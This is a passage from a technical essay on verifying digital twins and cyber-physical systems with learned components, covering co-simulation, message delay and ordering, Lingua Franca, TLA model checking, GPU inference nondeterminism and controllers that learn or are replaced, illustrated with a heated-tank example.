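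*Step revision in hybrid Co-simulation with FMI* (Cremona, Lohstroh and colleagues, 2016) addresses units that can't estimate their inputs accurately. Its master algorithm can revise a step it has already taken, so that the simulation stays within the error bounds of the units' solvers.

### A learned surrogate as a unit

Engineers sometimes replace a slow simulator with a surrogate, a neural network trained to reproduce its results much faster. FMI doesn't restrict how a unit computes its outputs, so a surrogate can provide the same three operations as any other unit. Machine learning was one reason FMI 3.0 added more functions for derivatives, according to slides from the Modelica Association (2021).

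Rollback is often easier for a surrogate than for the simulator it replaces. Ejersbo and colleagues warn that saving a unit's full state can be difficult, for example when its model runs in several threads. The state of a network with fixed weights may be just a short list of numbers, which a program can copy and restore. The copy must contain everything that affects later outputs, such as recent inputs or the state of a random number generator. If the network keeps learning during the simulation, the copy must also contain its weights and the training algorithm's state.

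Step sizes cause more trouble. A network trained only to predict the tank's temperature one second ahead can't predict it 0.44 seconds ahead. The network breaks the assumption that a unit can always take a smaller step, so the co-simulation can't use it when another unit has an event between whole seconds.

The obvious remedy is to make the step size h an input to the network, so that it can accept any step. But its result may then depend on how an interval is divided into steps. Suppose the surrogate has learned the formula x + h(u − 0.1x), which is exact for h = 1. From 40 degrees at full heating, a one-second step gives 46, while two half-second steps give 43 and then 45.85. Adding an unrelated unit that makes the master stop halfway therefore changes the tank's simulated temperature. Ordinary solvers also have errors of this kind, but many estimate the error and shorten their steps to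 keep it small. A network does this only if someone adds a similar check.

A surrogate can also accept a step and miss an important event inside it. In the test with the stuck heater, the tank goes from 56 to 58 degrees, the cut-out opens, and the tank then cools to 54.7 by the end of the second. A surrogate trained on readings taken once per second could predict 54.7 perfectly, but the master would receive only 56 and then 54.7, and the alarm would stay off. The surrogate still complies with the step-size rule, which requires a unit to complete the steps it accepts but not to detect events inside them.

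A better design for this tank is to train the network to predict the rate of change, dx/dt, and leave the stepping to an ordinary solver. FMI supports this through its model exchange interface, where a unit supplies derivatives and the importing tool solves the equations. The unit can also supply x − 58, which changes sign when the cut-out opens. The solver can then take steps of any size and use the sign change to locate the event, although its results are only as accurate as the network's learned rate.

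Retraining raises a further problem, because a twin that runs alongside its plant can't always stop for an update. Ejersbo and colleagues built fmiSwap to replace units during a simulation, and demonstrated it by replacing a simulated water tank's controller with one that accounts for leaks. Conditions on the model's variables determine when the new unit starts and when its outputs take effect. But the program checks a file for new instructions at the start of every cycle, so the result also depends on when someone saves that file. To reproduce such a run, an engineer has to record the cycle in which the instructions arrived and treat it as another input. The new unit also needs a suitable starting state. The old network's internal values may be meaningless in a retrained one, so the engineer would have to initialise it from physical quantities such as the temperature.

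## Delay and message order between plant and twin

All parts of a synchronous program share one tick, and a co-simulation has a master that controls when each unit advances. A working plant usually has neither. The thermometer, the controller and the twin may run on three machines, each with its own clock, and exchange messages over a network.

Components are asynchronous if their steps don't follow a common tick, so one may take four steps while another takes one. A message's delay is the time between sending and receipt. If the delay varies, a message sent later can arrive before an earlier one, which engineers call reordering.

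Reordered commands can overheat the tank. Suppose the controller reads 40 and sends the command 10. A few seconds later it reads 50 and sends 5, which would hold the tank at 50. If the 5 arrives before the 10 and the heater applies the most recently received command, it runs at 10. If the network then loses the next few commands, the tank warms from 50 to 55, 59.5 and then 63.55.

### A command that acts one tick late

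A constant delay can do the same damage with every message in order. For a large neural network, an engineer may have only a rough summary of its behaviour. Suppose all we know about the controller is that its commands never exceed 10, and never exceed 6 once the reading is 54 or more. Without delay, this is enough to keep the tank at or below 60. Now let each command act one tick late:

x(k+1) = 0.9 x(k) + u(k−1).

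Suppose the tank is just under 55 and the sensor reads a degree too low. The reading is just under 54, so the controller may send 10. The previous command, also 10, takes the tank to 0.9 × 55 + 10 = 59.5. At the next tick the new 10 takes effect, and the tank reaches 0.9 × 59.5 + 10 = 63.55. By now the controller has detected the rise and limits its commands to 6. But a heater at 6 balances the heat loss at 60, so the temperature may fall towards 60 without ever reaching it.

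The learned rule, 0.5(60 − r), fits this summary and still tolerates the delay, as the induction with k = 3 showed. The summary omits the fact that the rule's command has already fallen to 6 at a reading of 48. Replacing 54 with 49 in the summary makes the delayed loop safe again. A command above 6 is then issued only when the tank is below 50, so the tank reaches at most 55 at the next tick and 59.5 when the command acts. Any other command adds at most 6, which can't take the tank from 60 or below to above 60.

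The rule itself fails if the delay is long enough. If the heater never uses a command more than two ticks late, the tank never exceeds about 58.3, whatever order the commands arrive in. If every command is three ticks late, a tank that warms past 40 at full power gets four more ticks of full heat before the first smaller command takes effect, and it again reaches 60.6.

### Islands with their own ticks

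In a globally asynchronous, locally synchronous design, programs that run close together form a synchronous island with its own ticks, and the islands exchange data through buffers. Distant machines therefore don't need a common tick. *TiLA* (Park, Easwaran and Andalam, 2020) uses this design to define how the parts of a twin combine.

TiLA stands for "twin-in-the-loop architecture", and its islands are called clock-domains. At each tick of a clock-domain, all its models take their inputs, compute together and send their outputs. First-in, first-out queues connect models in different domains. For two domains, three rules define the twin's possible next steps: one domain ticks alone, the other ticks alone, or both tick together. The only general condition is that no domain waits forever.

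If the tank and controller are in different domains, these rules allow the tank to tick four times for each tick of the controller, so the run that reaches 60.6 is a legitimate behaviour of the twin. The condition against waiting forever guarantees only that the controller will eventually react, possibly after the tank has overheated. To prove that the tank stays within the limit of 60, an engineer has to add a bound on how far one domain can run ahead of the other.

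The delay can remain even when both models are in one domain. In the TiLA case study, every signal between models arrives one tick late, which avoids circular dependencies within a tick. The same delay allowed the value of 63.55 in the tank example.

The case study is a production line where a robot assembles electronic parts and a camera station inspects them. The twin combines differential equations for the robot, a Petri net for the camera station and controllers in the synchronous language Esterel. Observers timed each inspection. In normal operation, 235 inspections took between 990 and 1,530 milliseconds. When inspections took longer, the application compared the plant's data with the twin's predictions to tell a faulty conveyor motor from a faulty robot arm.

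The data came from a simulated plant. In a separate test, Park and colleagues replaced five detailed robot models with simple state machines, which cut the average computing time per tick from 778 to 392 microseconds. The experiments show that such a twin can run fast enough to diagnose faults during operation, but they include no proof about the closed loop.

### Handling events in timestamp order

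Another remedy is to put a timestamp on every message and make receivers handle messages in timestamp order. *Reactors* (Lohstroh, 2020) develops a model of computation on this basis. A reactor is a component with its own state, input and output ports, and reactions, which are pieces of code that run when an input or a timer triggers them. Programmers connect reactors in a language called Lingua Franca and write the reactions in C, Python, Rust or another common language.

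Each event carries a tag (t, n), the same superdense time that some co-simulation masters use. A reactor handles its events in tag order and runs reactions that share a tag in a fixed order. In Lohstroh's example, an aircraft door has to process "disarm" before "open", even if "open" arrives first.

But when "open" arrives, the door's computer can't tell whether a message sent earlier is still on its way, so it has to wait. *Consistency vs. Availability in Distributed Real-Time Systems* (Lee, Akella and colleagues, 2023) shows how to calculate how long it must wait.

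Suppose a reading takes up to 180 milliseconds to reach the tank's controller, and a command takes up to 460 milliseconds to reach the heater. Each figure is the sum of the sender's computing time, the network delay and the error between the two clocks. The receiver can't separate these three, so a slow neural network does as much harm as a slow connection.

Take a reading with the timestamp 5.000 seconds. The controller waits until its own clock shows 5.180 before it handles events with that timestamp. If the command has the same timestamp, the heater may have to wait until 5.640. The programmer can shorten this wait by adding a logical delay, which gives the command a later timestamp:

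| Logical delay | Command's timestamp | Heater can act at | Wait after the timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.000 | 5.640 | 640 ms |
| 500 ms | 5.500 | 5.640 | 140 ms |
| 1 second | 6.000 | 6.000 | None |

Lee and colleagues call the logical delay "inconsistency", because the heater acts on information that is out of date by that amount, and they call the wait "unavailability". Here the wait is the total latency minus the logical delay, or zero if the difference is negative. Their theorem extends this to networks of any shape.

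If one machine simulates the tank and another simulates the controller, messages travel between them in a loop. The total logical delay around the loop must then be at least as large as the total latency. With a logical delay of 500 milliseconds and a latency of 640 milliseconds, the simulation would fall another 140 milliseconds behind on each trip around the loop, and no finite waiting time would be enough.

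A logical delay of one second makes every command one tick late, but the delay is now the same in every run, and the earlier proof of the learned rule with a late heater applies. Network timing can vary within the bounds without changing any temperature. This determinacy is relative to the timestamps. A local clock assigns timestamps to measurements from outside, so the timestamps are part of the input.

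Teper, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca*, tested the approach on existing robot software. ROS 2 is a widely used system for connecting the programs in a robot, and the order in which it handles messages depends on timing. Their tool runs ROS 2 applications under Lingua Franca without changing the application code. On a small example and on a reference system for the self-driving software Autoware, execution order varied between runs in ordinary ROS 2 but stayed fixed under Lingua Franca, and the time from input to output became consistent.

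Applications in which several programs send on one ROS 2 channel can't be converted, because the receiver can't tell which program sent a message. Kahn's single-writer rule excludes this kind of merge, and so do Teper and colleagues.

### Deriving a model from the program

A Lingua Franca program lists its connections, timers and logical delays explicitly, so a tool can work out from the program what can happen and when. Lin, Manerkar and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Building Verifiable CPS using Lingua Franca*, built a verifier that does this for reactions written in C. The engineer adds a requirement with time limits to the program, and the verifier generates logical axioms that describe how the program runs. Under these axioms, for example, reactions run in tag order, a reaction runs exactly when one of its triggers is present, and an event on a connection with a delay of 5 milliseconds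 appears at the other end with a timestamp 5 milliseconds later. The verifier also translates the C code into statements of the form "if this condition holds, this variable has this value". An SMT solver then looks for a run that satisfies all the axioms but breaks the requirement.

The solver can search only runs of a limited length, so the verifier first calculates what length is enough. It simulates a worst case in which every reaction produces every output it can, and counts the reactions that fit within the requirement's time limits. One test program is a car's emergency braking system. If the system requests a stop in the first 10 milliseconds, the brakes must act within 55 milliseconds of the request. The solver must therefore cover 65 milliseconds, in which at most 13 reactions can run. The requirement holds, but processing takes 50 milliseconds and the message to the brakes takes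 5, which uses all the time allowed. When Lin and colleagues increased the message delay to 6 milliseconds, the verifier reported a violation.

The verifier was tested on 22 small programs, nine of them unsafe, and gave the right answer for 21. The median time was 15.9 seconds. A thermostat took 13.6 seconds, while an elevator with 13 reactions took almost 23 minutes. The verifier couldn't handle a traffic light because it supports only a subset of C, without loops or pointers, and the traffic light's code went beyond that subset. The tank's two ReLUs need only `if` statements, but code for larger neural networks normally uses loops.

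*PolyVer* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) removed much of this restriction. A language model proposes a short description of what each reaction does, and existing checkers for C and Rust accept or reject it, so a wrong guess wastes time but can't produce a false proof. PolyVer handled all 22 programs, including the traffic light. On a different computer, the elevator took about 12 minutes, but the thermostat took more than three minutes, with nearly all of that time spent generating descriptions.

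The 2023 verifier can check only requirements that have a time limit. For example, it could show that the tank level stays at or below 60 for the first ten seconds, whereas Kind 2's induction covered all time. It also leaves out two features that are important here: outside events timestamped by a physical clock, and deadlines, which programs use to detect lateness. Its proofs therefore apply only to programs whose messages all arrive in time. *Model Checking Software* adds that a model that moves from tag to tag reflects the physical state only under certain conditions, and that even a more detailed model may need to include properties of the hardware.

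### Checking every order of events

One can also let messages arrive in any order and have a program check every case. *Formal Verification of Digital Twins with the Temporal Logic of Actions*, by Huang, Topcu and colleagues, does this for a drone. The twin receives sensor data by Bluetooth, estimates the drone's structural health, and sends back commands for gentle or aggressive manoeuvres.

The Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA) describes a system by its possible starting states, the steps it can take and its fairness assumptions, which rule out certain steps remaining possible forever without happening. Huang and colleagues represented the drone's health as a whole number to make the number of states finite. They also replaced probabilities with plain alternatives, so that a manoeuvre either damages the drone or doesn't. Each channel is a queue, but the receiver can take messages out of order,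 up to a limit on the delay. The model checker TLC then visits every state the system can reach under every interleaving of the steps.

The twin's estimate must eventually come within a stated margin of the drone's real health. Huang and colleagues divide this main requirement into smaller ones for each step. The inputs must be valid and come from about the same time, the step must follow its intended logic, and any underlying model must be correct. TLC checks the first two. The third is often an assumption, for example that the predictive model is right, that the physics matches the real drone, or that the Bluetooth receiver works. A neural network's accuracy would also be an assumption.

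Another requirement was that each command the drone executes be newer than the one before. TLC found a violation within a few steps. The drone had executed a default command because nothing had arrived yet. It then received a command from the twin with the same timestamp and executed that too, because the specification had no check on the age of incoming commands. Huang and colleagues added a condition that the drone accept only commands with a strictly newer timestamp.

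The same condition would have prevented the accident with the swapped commands, because the heater would have discarded the older command of 10 once it had the newer command of 5. The condition would not have prevented the run to 63.55, where each command is the newest available but acts too late.

The fault was in a draft of the specification. Developers still have to write the drone's software and show that it matches the specification. Deriving the model from the program, as the Lingua Franca verifier does, avoids the need to show separately that the two match.

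Exhaustive checking also takes a lot of computing time. The baseline model, with only two sensors and a starting health of 2, had 12.6 million distinct states and took 15 hours to check on a 64-core machine. Adding a third sensor raised the time to 48 hours. Raising the baseline's starting health to 3 instead nearly doubled the number of states. Oddly, splitting one of the drone's steps in two cut the number to 1.2 million. Huang and colleagues suggest that TLC could simplify the finer steps more effectively. The new version may also rule out some behaviours, which would be worth checking before anyone relied on it. The tank's temperature, in tenths of a degree from 0 to 60, has 601 possible values, while the drone's health had three, so a solver that reasons about arithmetic seems a better choice for the tank than one that lists states.

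### When a message is later than the bound

Lingua Franca determines the order of events while the system runs, so a test or proof has to consider only one order for each set of timestamped inputs, but the system must always allow for the longest delay. A system verified by exhaustive checking can instead act on messages as they arrive, but the proof must cover every possible order. Two machines that take ten steps each can interleave them in 184,756 ways, although many of these lead to the same states.

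Waiting is unnecessary for the tank alone, because the learned rule is safe with any mixture of delays up to two ticks. For a twin with dozens of models, timestamps look like the better starting point, because they preserve the first premise. Exhaustive checking is more useful for links where the software can't enforce message order, such as a radio channel to another supplier's equipment.

Both methods assume a bound on delay, and *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem* (2021) acknowledges that any such bound may be exceeded in practice. The TLA model assumes that delay is limited and that messages eventually arrive. If a real message violates either assumption, the proof no longer covers what happens next, and nothing raises an alarm unless the designers have added a separate check.

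Lingua Franca can detect the violation, and the consequences depend on how the machines coordinate. With centralised coordination, a machine can't advance to a tag until a coordinator confirms that no earlier events can still arrive. A late message delays everything that depends on it, but the order stays correct. With decentralised coordination, each machine waits for a fixed time and then proceeds, so it stays responsive, but a late message may arrive after the machine has handled messages with later tags.

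Lee and colleagues give an example for each. Self-driving cars that share an intersection should wait until they agree on who may enter. A car's brake pedal should work immediately, even if the vision system hasn't reported yet. In both cases the programmer can supply a fault handler, code that runs when the program detects the violation. Determinacy isn't guaranteed for runs that use a handler.

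The obvious handler for the tank switches the heater off, because an unheated tank only cools. But Lingua Franca tests a deadline when the reaction starts, so if the link is cut completely, a heater waiting for the coordinator's permission may never reach the test. The handler would then not run, and the heater would stay at its last setting. Decentralised coordination is safer here because the heater's own clock keeps running without a network. A local timer can detect a missing command and switch the heater off at the next tick. The tank then stays below 60, but in a long outage it will cool below 45 and fail any requirement to stay warm.

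## When a learned component counts as a stream function

The tank's controller has so far been a formula with two ReLUs, which is about as tame as a learned component gets. Engineers install much larger models, often on hardware they share with other people. The third premise requires such a model to be a stream function, and the other checks rely on more than that. Together they need four properties:

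- The same input streams always give the same output streams. Kahn's theorem depends on this.
- Each firing takes and produces a fixed number of values, as the balance equations require.
- Each step finishes within a known time, or the synchronous hypothesis fails.
- The code and the weights stay the same, because a proof covers only the program that someone checked.

Six common arrangements compare as follows.

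| Arrangement | Function | Fixed rates | Bounded time | Fixed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network on its own processor | Yes | Yes | Yes, on suitable hardware | Yes |
| Frozen network on a shared server | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Network that picks actions at random | Only if the random numbers are an input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language-model agent with tools | Only if tool results are an input | No | No | Yes |
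| Network that learns while it runs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Network that someone replaces | Only if the version is an input | Not always | Not always | No |

### Frozen networks

Engineers usually train a network first and then freeze its weights. A frozen feedforward network, like the tank's, computes each output from the current input alone. A frozen recurrent network also has a state s, which it updates at every step:

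(y(k), s(k+1)) = g(x(k), s(k)).

If the network always starts in the same state s(0), output y(0) depends only on input x(0), y(1) only on x(0) and x(1), and so on. Each new input adds one output without changing the earlier ones, so the network is a continuous function in Kahn's sense that consumes one value and produces one value at each step. A network that finds objects in camera images is also a function, even though nobody can write down exactly what it should compute.

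Such networks fit into the block diagrams that control engineers already use. *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2025) compared Simulink models of eight systems, including a chemical reactor. Each system had one version with a conventional controller and one with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. On average, the learned versions had 25.7% more core blocks and 20.5% more connections.

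The time limit is harder to check, even for a plain feedforward network, which performs the same operations whatever its input. Lee, Choi and Park (2026), in *Hidden Costs for Inference with Deep Network on Embedded System Devices*, timed ten image classifiers on an embedded device and found that the number of multiplications is a limited guide to running time because it leaves out other computations between the network's arrays.

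Engineers calculate a worst-case execution time, an upper bound on how long the network can take to run. A program derives this bound from the machine code and a model of the processor, so the code has to be simple enough to analyse. Timing the network in tests doesn't give such a bound. *ACETONE* (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that turns a trained feedforward network into C code that is simple enough for this analysis.

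In *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) calculated a limit on the execution time of each layer of a network modelled on GoogLeNet, an image classifier. On one core, the limits add up to 29 billion cycles. When they divided the layers among four cores and counted the time spent waiting for the slowest core, the total was 26.8 billion. The gain is only 8% because two early layers, which have to run one after the other, account for most of the work. At a billion cycles per second, that would take nearly 27 seconds, so this network could not control the tank, which has a one-second tick. The tank's own network needs only a handful of operations.

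These limits depend on assumptions about the hardware. Cores that share a memory slow one another down, and Aït-Aïssa and colleagues allowed for this with a safety margin instead of analysing it. Their analysis tool also didn't support the processor they ran the code on, so they calculated the limits for a different one and couldn't compare them with the measured times. The measurements still show why a calculated limit is worth having, because one layer took about 500,000 cycles in nine runs out of ten and far longer in the other.

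A processor can also prevent the interference. Kirschner, Dudzik and colleagues (2025) explain in *MultiVic* that graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large networks, have unpredictable timing, partly because their cores compete for shared memory. In their design, each core has a private memory, and a separate core moves data between the memories on a schedule that a compiler can work out in advance. The running time of a large matrix multiplication hardly varied over 100 runs.

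This design is slower and less flexible. The prototype took 4.3 seconds to multiply two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices. The fixed schedule also requires a data flow that does not depend on the input. This rules out shortcuts such as skipping multiplications by zero, unless the schedule reserves enough time for cases where none can be skipped. A mixture-of-experts layer would need similar reserves, because the input determines which experts run.

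A network can meet the first requirement and fail this one. For example, correct heater commands can overheat the tank if they arrive three ticks late. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) treats stable output and reliable timing as independent properties, based on experiments in which programs competed for the same chip.

### Rounding and other people's requests

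Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100, then does the same with the second 0.4 and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A neural network consists mostly of long sums, and a GPU splits each sum among many cores.

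*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows that a language model's results differ between runs mainly because the server's load changes. The server combines requests from many users into a batch, whose size depends on the load, and the GPU's routines, called kernels, split their sums differently for different batch sizes. Many engineers had assumed that the cause was cores finishing in a different order each time, but the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one GPU, gave exactly the same bits.

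The server is therefore a function of all users' requests together, but not of one user's requests alone. In Kahn's terms, the user's model leaves out an input channel, which carries other users' requests. Besides affecting rounding, those requests can also affect which experts are chosen in some mixture-of-experts models. *DiFR* (2025) points out that this choice can depend on the other requests in the batch because each expert has limited capacity.

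The effect on a language model can be large. These models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same request should always produce the same output. Thinking Machines Lab sent one model the same request 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens" and eight with "New York City".

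A model's answers vary more when the hardware also changes. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models in twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With greedy decoding, a reasoning model's answers to the same question could differ in length by 9,000 tokens. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared three types of GPU on twelve combinations of model and test. Depending on the combination, 31–100% of problems got a different answer on at least one type of GPU. On a single type, changing only the batch altered up to 25% of answers.

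More precise arithmetic reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A rounding difference changes the text only if it reverses the order of the two most probable tokens. Cooper and colleagues found that in about 1% of positions, the first was at most about 10% more probable than the second. They also found that each tenfold increase in precision makes reversals about ten times rarer but never eliminates them.

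A heater command has no such contests, because a tiny change in the calculation makes only a tiny change in the heating. Suppose two runs of the tank start at the same temperature, and rounding makes their commands for the same reading differ by at most δ at each tick. The tank and its rule shrink any existing temperature difference to at most 0.9 of its size per tick, so a difference of d becomes at most 0.9d + δ at the next tick, and the difference never exceeds 10δ. If δ is a millionth of a degree, the runs stay within a hundred-thousandth of a degree of each other, while the proof of the limit leaves a margin of 5.5 degrees. Strictly speaking, the controller is no longer a function, but an engineer can keep the proof by allowing for an extra error of δ in each command, which wouldn't work for a loop that amplifies small differences.

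Aircraft engineers already work with tolerances of this kind. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), Valot, Fabre and colleagues took a recurrent network that estimates a helicopter's weight, rebuilt it by hand in SCADE and ran it on an embedded processor. Its outputs differed from the trained network's by at most 0.0000007, within the tolerance of 0.008. A version with a coarser number format was off by 0.02 and failed. They measured these differences on 4,288 test inputs, so they haven't proved that the tolerance holds for every input.

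### What reproducible output costs

A learned component that outputs text counts as a stream function only if it gives exactly the same text for the same input. Thinking Machines Lab wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers in its test were then identical. In a separate speed test, the standard server handled 1,000 requests in 26 seconds, while the reproducible one took 55 seconds at first and 42 seconds with an improved kernel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of about 34% for a later version.

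One request that needs a reproducible answer can slow down every other request in its batch. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a server that produced 931 tokens per second for eleven ordinary requests. When one of the eleven needed a reproducible answer, the whole batch had to use slower kernels, and output fell to about 415 tokens per second.

Their alternative generates tokens the fast way and then recomputes them in blocks of a fixed size, so that the second calculation always adds numbers in the same order. If a token differs, the server goes back to the last one that matched and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction. This method suits a chatbot but is less attractive for a controller. It makes the output a function of the input again, but each correction delays the answer, which can then miss its time limit.

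All these methods assume one type of GPU. Cooper and colleagues wrote kernels whose order of addition depends only on the size of the matrices, and these gave identical bits on all three GPU types. Their system was 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than the more precise arithmetic that Yuan and colleagues proposed. One problem still got different answers because they hadn't replaced a kernel in another part of the model.

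For a plant, the simplest fix is a dedicated machine that always runs the same software and handles one request at a time. The batch size never changes, so the order of addition stays the same. But the operator pays for hardware that is idle much of the time.

### Actions drawn at random

Reinforcement learning often produces a policy that gives each possible action a probability and then draws one. The randomness helps the system explore during training, and some systems keep it afterwards. In the tank, such a controller might compute

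u = 0.5(60 − r) + w,

clipped to the range from 0 to 10 as before, where w is a random number that changes at every tick.

The same reading can now lead to many commands, so the controller is a function of the readings r and the random numbers w together, not of the readings alone. If a separate process supplies the random numbers on their own channel, the network satisfies Kahn's rules again. In practice, a generator calculates the numbers from a starting value, the seed, so an engineer can repeat a run by reusing the seed. Each component needs its own generator, because if two components share one, the order in which they run determines which number each one gets.

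A seed controls only the randomness of sampling. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes this randomness from the effects of rounding and batching, which need reproducible kernels. A system can use both a seed and reproducible kernels, and the reproducible server that LMSYS describes also works with sampled text.

The temperature limit has to hold for every sequence of random numbers, and a proof for one seed covers only one sequence. The induction for the original rule gave a next temperature of at most 54.5, with the worst case at 60 degrees. The random number can add w to this, so the tank stays within its limit as long as w never exceeds 5.5. Kind 2 can prove this by treating w as one more input with a stated range.

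If w follows a normal distribution, it has no upper limit, and some sequences do overheat the tank. The engineer can then only prove a bound on the probability of overheating. With a standard deviation of 1, w exceeds 5.5 about once in 53 million draws. A day has 86,400 ticks, so the chance of passing 60 during a day is at most about 1 in 600. Over a year, the same calculation gives a bound of about 0.6, which is too high to guarantee safety. The true risk is far smaller because the tank is normally near 50, not 60, but proving that requires tracking the temperature's probability distribution from tick to tick. The result also depends on the generator producing the assumed distribution.

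It is much easier to cut w off at 5.5, or to remove the randomness by always using the average action. Either change makes the controller slightly different from the one that was trained, so its performance needs to be tested again.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent reads a description of the situation, writes reasoning and then outputs an action. It may call outside tools, such as a database or a weather service, and make further calls depending on the results. The length of the text and the number of calls vary with the input, so the agent has no fixed rates and no obvious time limit.

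Suppose the agent produces a token every 20 milliseconds, or 50 tokens in one tick of the tank. The 9,000-token variation that Yuan and colleagues found, with the same question and no deliberate randomness, would then amount to three minutes. They capped each answer of a reasoning model at 32,768 tokens, which at this speed limits the time to about eleven minutes. That is a valid bound, but it is too long for the tank's one-second tick. Each token also takes longer as the text grows, because a standard language model refers back to everything before it. A limit on the number of tool calls limits the time only if each tool has its own deadline.

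An agent can also have inputs that its designer overlooked. In experiments by Cooper and colleagues, one model's standard prompt included the current date. When a series of tests ran past midnight, the date alone caused differences in up to 37.6% of problems, which looked just like hardware effects. The date and the results of every tool therefore have to be input streams.

Padding restores the fixed rates. The agent could always emit 50 values, filling unused places with a marker, or pack its whole answer into a single value of limited size. Either way, the system reserves time and memory for the longest allowed answer at every firing and cuts off any answer that exceeds the limit, possibly before the part that gives the action.

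A deadline with a fallback command restores the time limit. If the agent hasn't answered by the end of the tick, the heater switches off, as it does when the connection is lost. A tank at 50 then cools to 45 after one missed answer and to 40.5 after two, so a slow agent soon violates any requirement to stay warm. Whether an answer meets the deadline also depends on physical time, so to repeat a run, an engineer has to record which answers were in time and treat that record as another input.

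Taking the agent out of the fast loop is often better. The agent then only proposes a target p for the ordinary controller, which computes 0.5(p − r) at every tick and keeps the old target until a new one arrives. A small piece of code reduces any target above 71 to 71, the highest that the earlier induction allows. At 60 degrees, with a reading of 59, a target of 71 makes the next temperature 54 + 0.5 × (71 − 59) = 60. The induction depends only on p staying at or below 71, so it holds for any sequence of targets, whenever they arrive. The agent can be slow, random or wrong, and the tank still won't overheat. But the tank may get cold, because the proof allows a target of zero. The agent also has less influence than it would with direct control of the heater, which may defeat the purpose of installing it.

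### Networks that keep learning

A controller that keeps adjusting its weights during operation is still a stream function, because the weights are part of its state. Gaudelier and colleagues wrote training in Lustre with the weights as state. If the same data arrive in the same order and the arithmetic is reproducible, the weights go through the same values. LMSYS achieved this with fully reproducible reinforcement learning of a language model with 8 billion weights.

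A proof for the old weights no longer applies, however. Suppose the operators would like the tank at 55 instead of 50, and the controller learns its target p by a simple rule. After each tick, p rises by 3 if the reading was below 55 and falls by 3 otherwise. It starts at 60, for which the limit is proved. With an exact sensor and a start at 20, the run goes like this:

| Tick | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
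|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target p | 60 | 63 | 66 | 69 | 72 | 75 | 78 | 75 |
| Temperature | 20 | 28 | 35.2 | 41.7 | 47.5 | 52.8 | 57.5 | 61.7 |

While the tank warms up, the learning rule raises the target after every low reading, as if the target were too low. By the time the temperature passes 55, the target is so high that the heater stays at full power for another tick, and the tank exceeds its limit. This happens in every run from 20 degrees, so the fault is easy to reproduce, but the original proof did not reveal it.

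One repair is to limit what the network can learn. With p capped at 71, the proof from the agent example covers every target that the rule can produce. For a real network, this means proving the requirement for every combination of weights within chosen ranges. The ranges must be wide enough for the network to learn, but wide ranges may include dangerous combinations that training would never reach, and the proof then fails.

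Another option is to train a copy of the controller. The working controller keeps its old weights while the copy learns, and a checker then tries to prove that the copy meets the requirement. If it succeeds, the controller switches to the new weights between two ticks. The operator needs computing power for both training and checking, and the plant gets improvements late. For example, if a proof takes a day, the controller can adapt to the seasons but not to a change in the weather.

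The new proof also has to cover the state in which the change happens. If both versions of the controller keep a tank at or below 60 degrees whenever it starts there, the switch is safe at any tick. But if the new proof only covers tanks that start at 55 or below, neither proof covers a switch at 58, even though both are correct, and the system has to wait for the tank to cool to 55 before switching.

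The problem does not yet arise under the European guidance on machine learning in aircraft. According to Valot and colleagues, the guidance covers only models whose training ends before installation, and only functions whose failure would have less serious consequences.

### Networks that someone replaces

A network that learns follows a rule in the program, so one can calculate what it will become. When a supplier sends a new model, the program itself changes in a way the old program doesn't determine. The new model may have different rates and a longer running time, so the balance equations, the time limit and the safety proof all need checking again. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report from an international workshop, lists robots that adapt or reconfigure themselves as one of the difficulties in verification.

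The repair for learning also works here. The operator checks the new model first, then switches to it between ticks and records the tick. The operator also has to store the old model so it can keep running if the check fails. This assumes the operator controls the switch. If the model is on a supplier's server, the supplier can change it at any time, and the operator may not find out.

An operator can check whether a learned component has changed by running the same inputs through a trusted copy. *DiFR* explains that if the model, software and hardware are the same and the kernels are reproducible, the two outputs must match exactly, so any difference reveals a change. In practice, suppliers use various GPUs and their own kernels, so small differences are normal and an exact comparison would raise false alarms. The operator also needs a copy of the model, which many suppliers don't provide.

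The code that runs can change without an update. Some software tries several versions of a kernel when it starts and keeps the fastest. Cooper and colleagues repeated such a search on one GPU for nine matrix sizes, and for one size the search picked a different version the second time. A restart can therefore change the order of addition. Fixing the choice in advance prevents this, but the chosen version may not be the fastest on every machine.

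### Which of these failures come from learning

None of these failures comes from learning itself, because a hand-written program in the network's place could have them too. On a shared GPU, its sums would also depend on the batch size. It would be unpredictable if it drew random numbers, and a supplier could replace it just as easily. A hand-written search that runs until it finds a good plan has no fixed running time either, so the agent's variable running time comes from how language models work, not from their training. Engineers can avoid these failures by installing the component differently or choosing another kind of model.

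Learning during operation is the exception, because it changes the weights by design. It preserves the first three properties but breaks the fourth. Conventional self-tuning controllers have the same problem, but they usually adjust a few parameters with known meanings, while a network may adjust millions.

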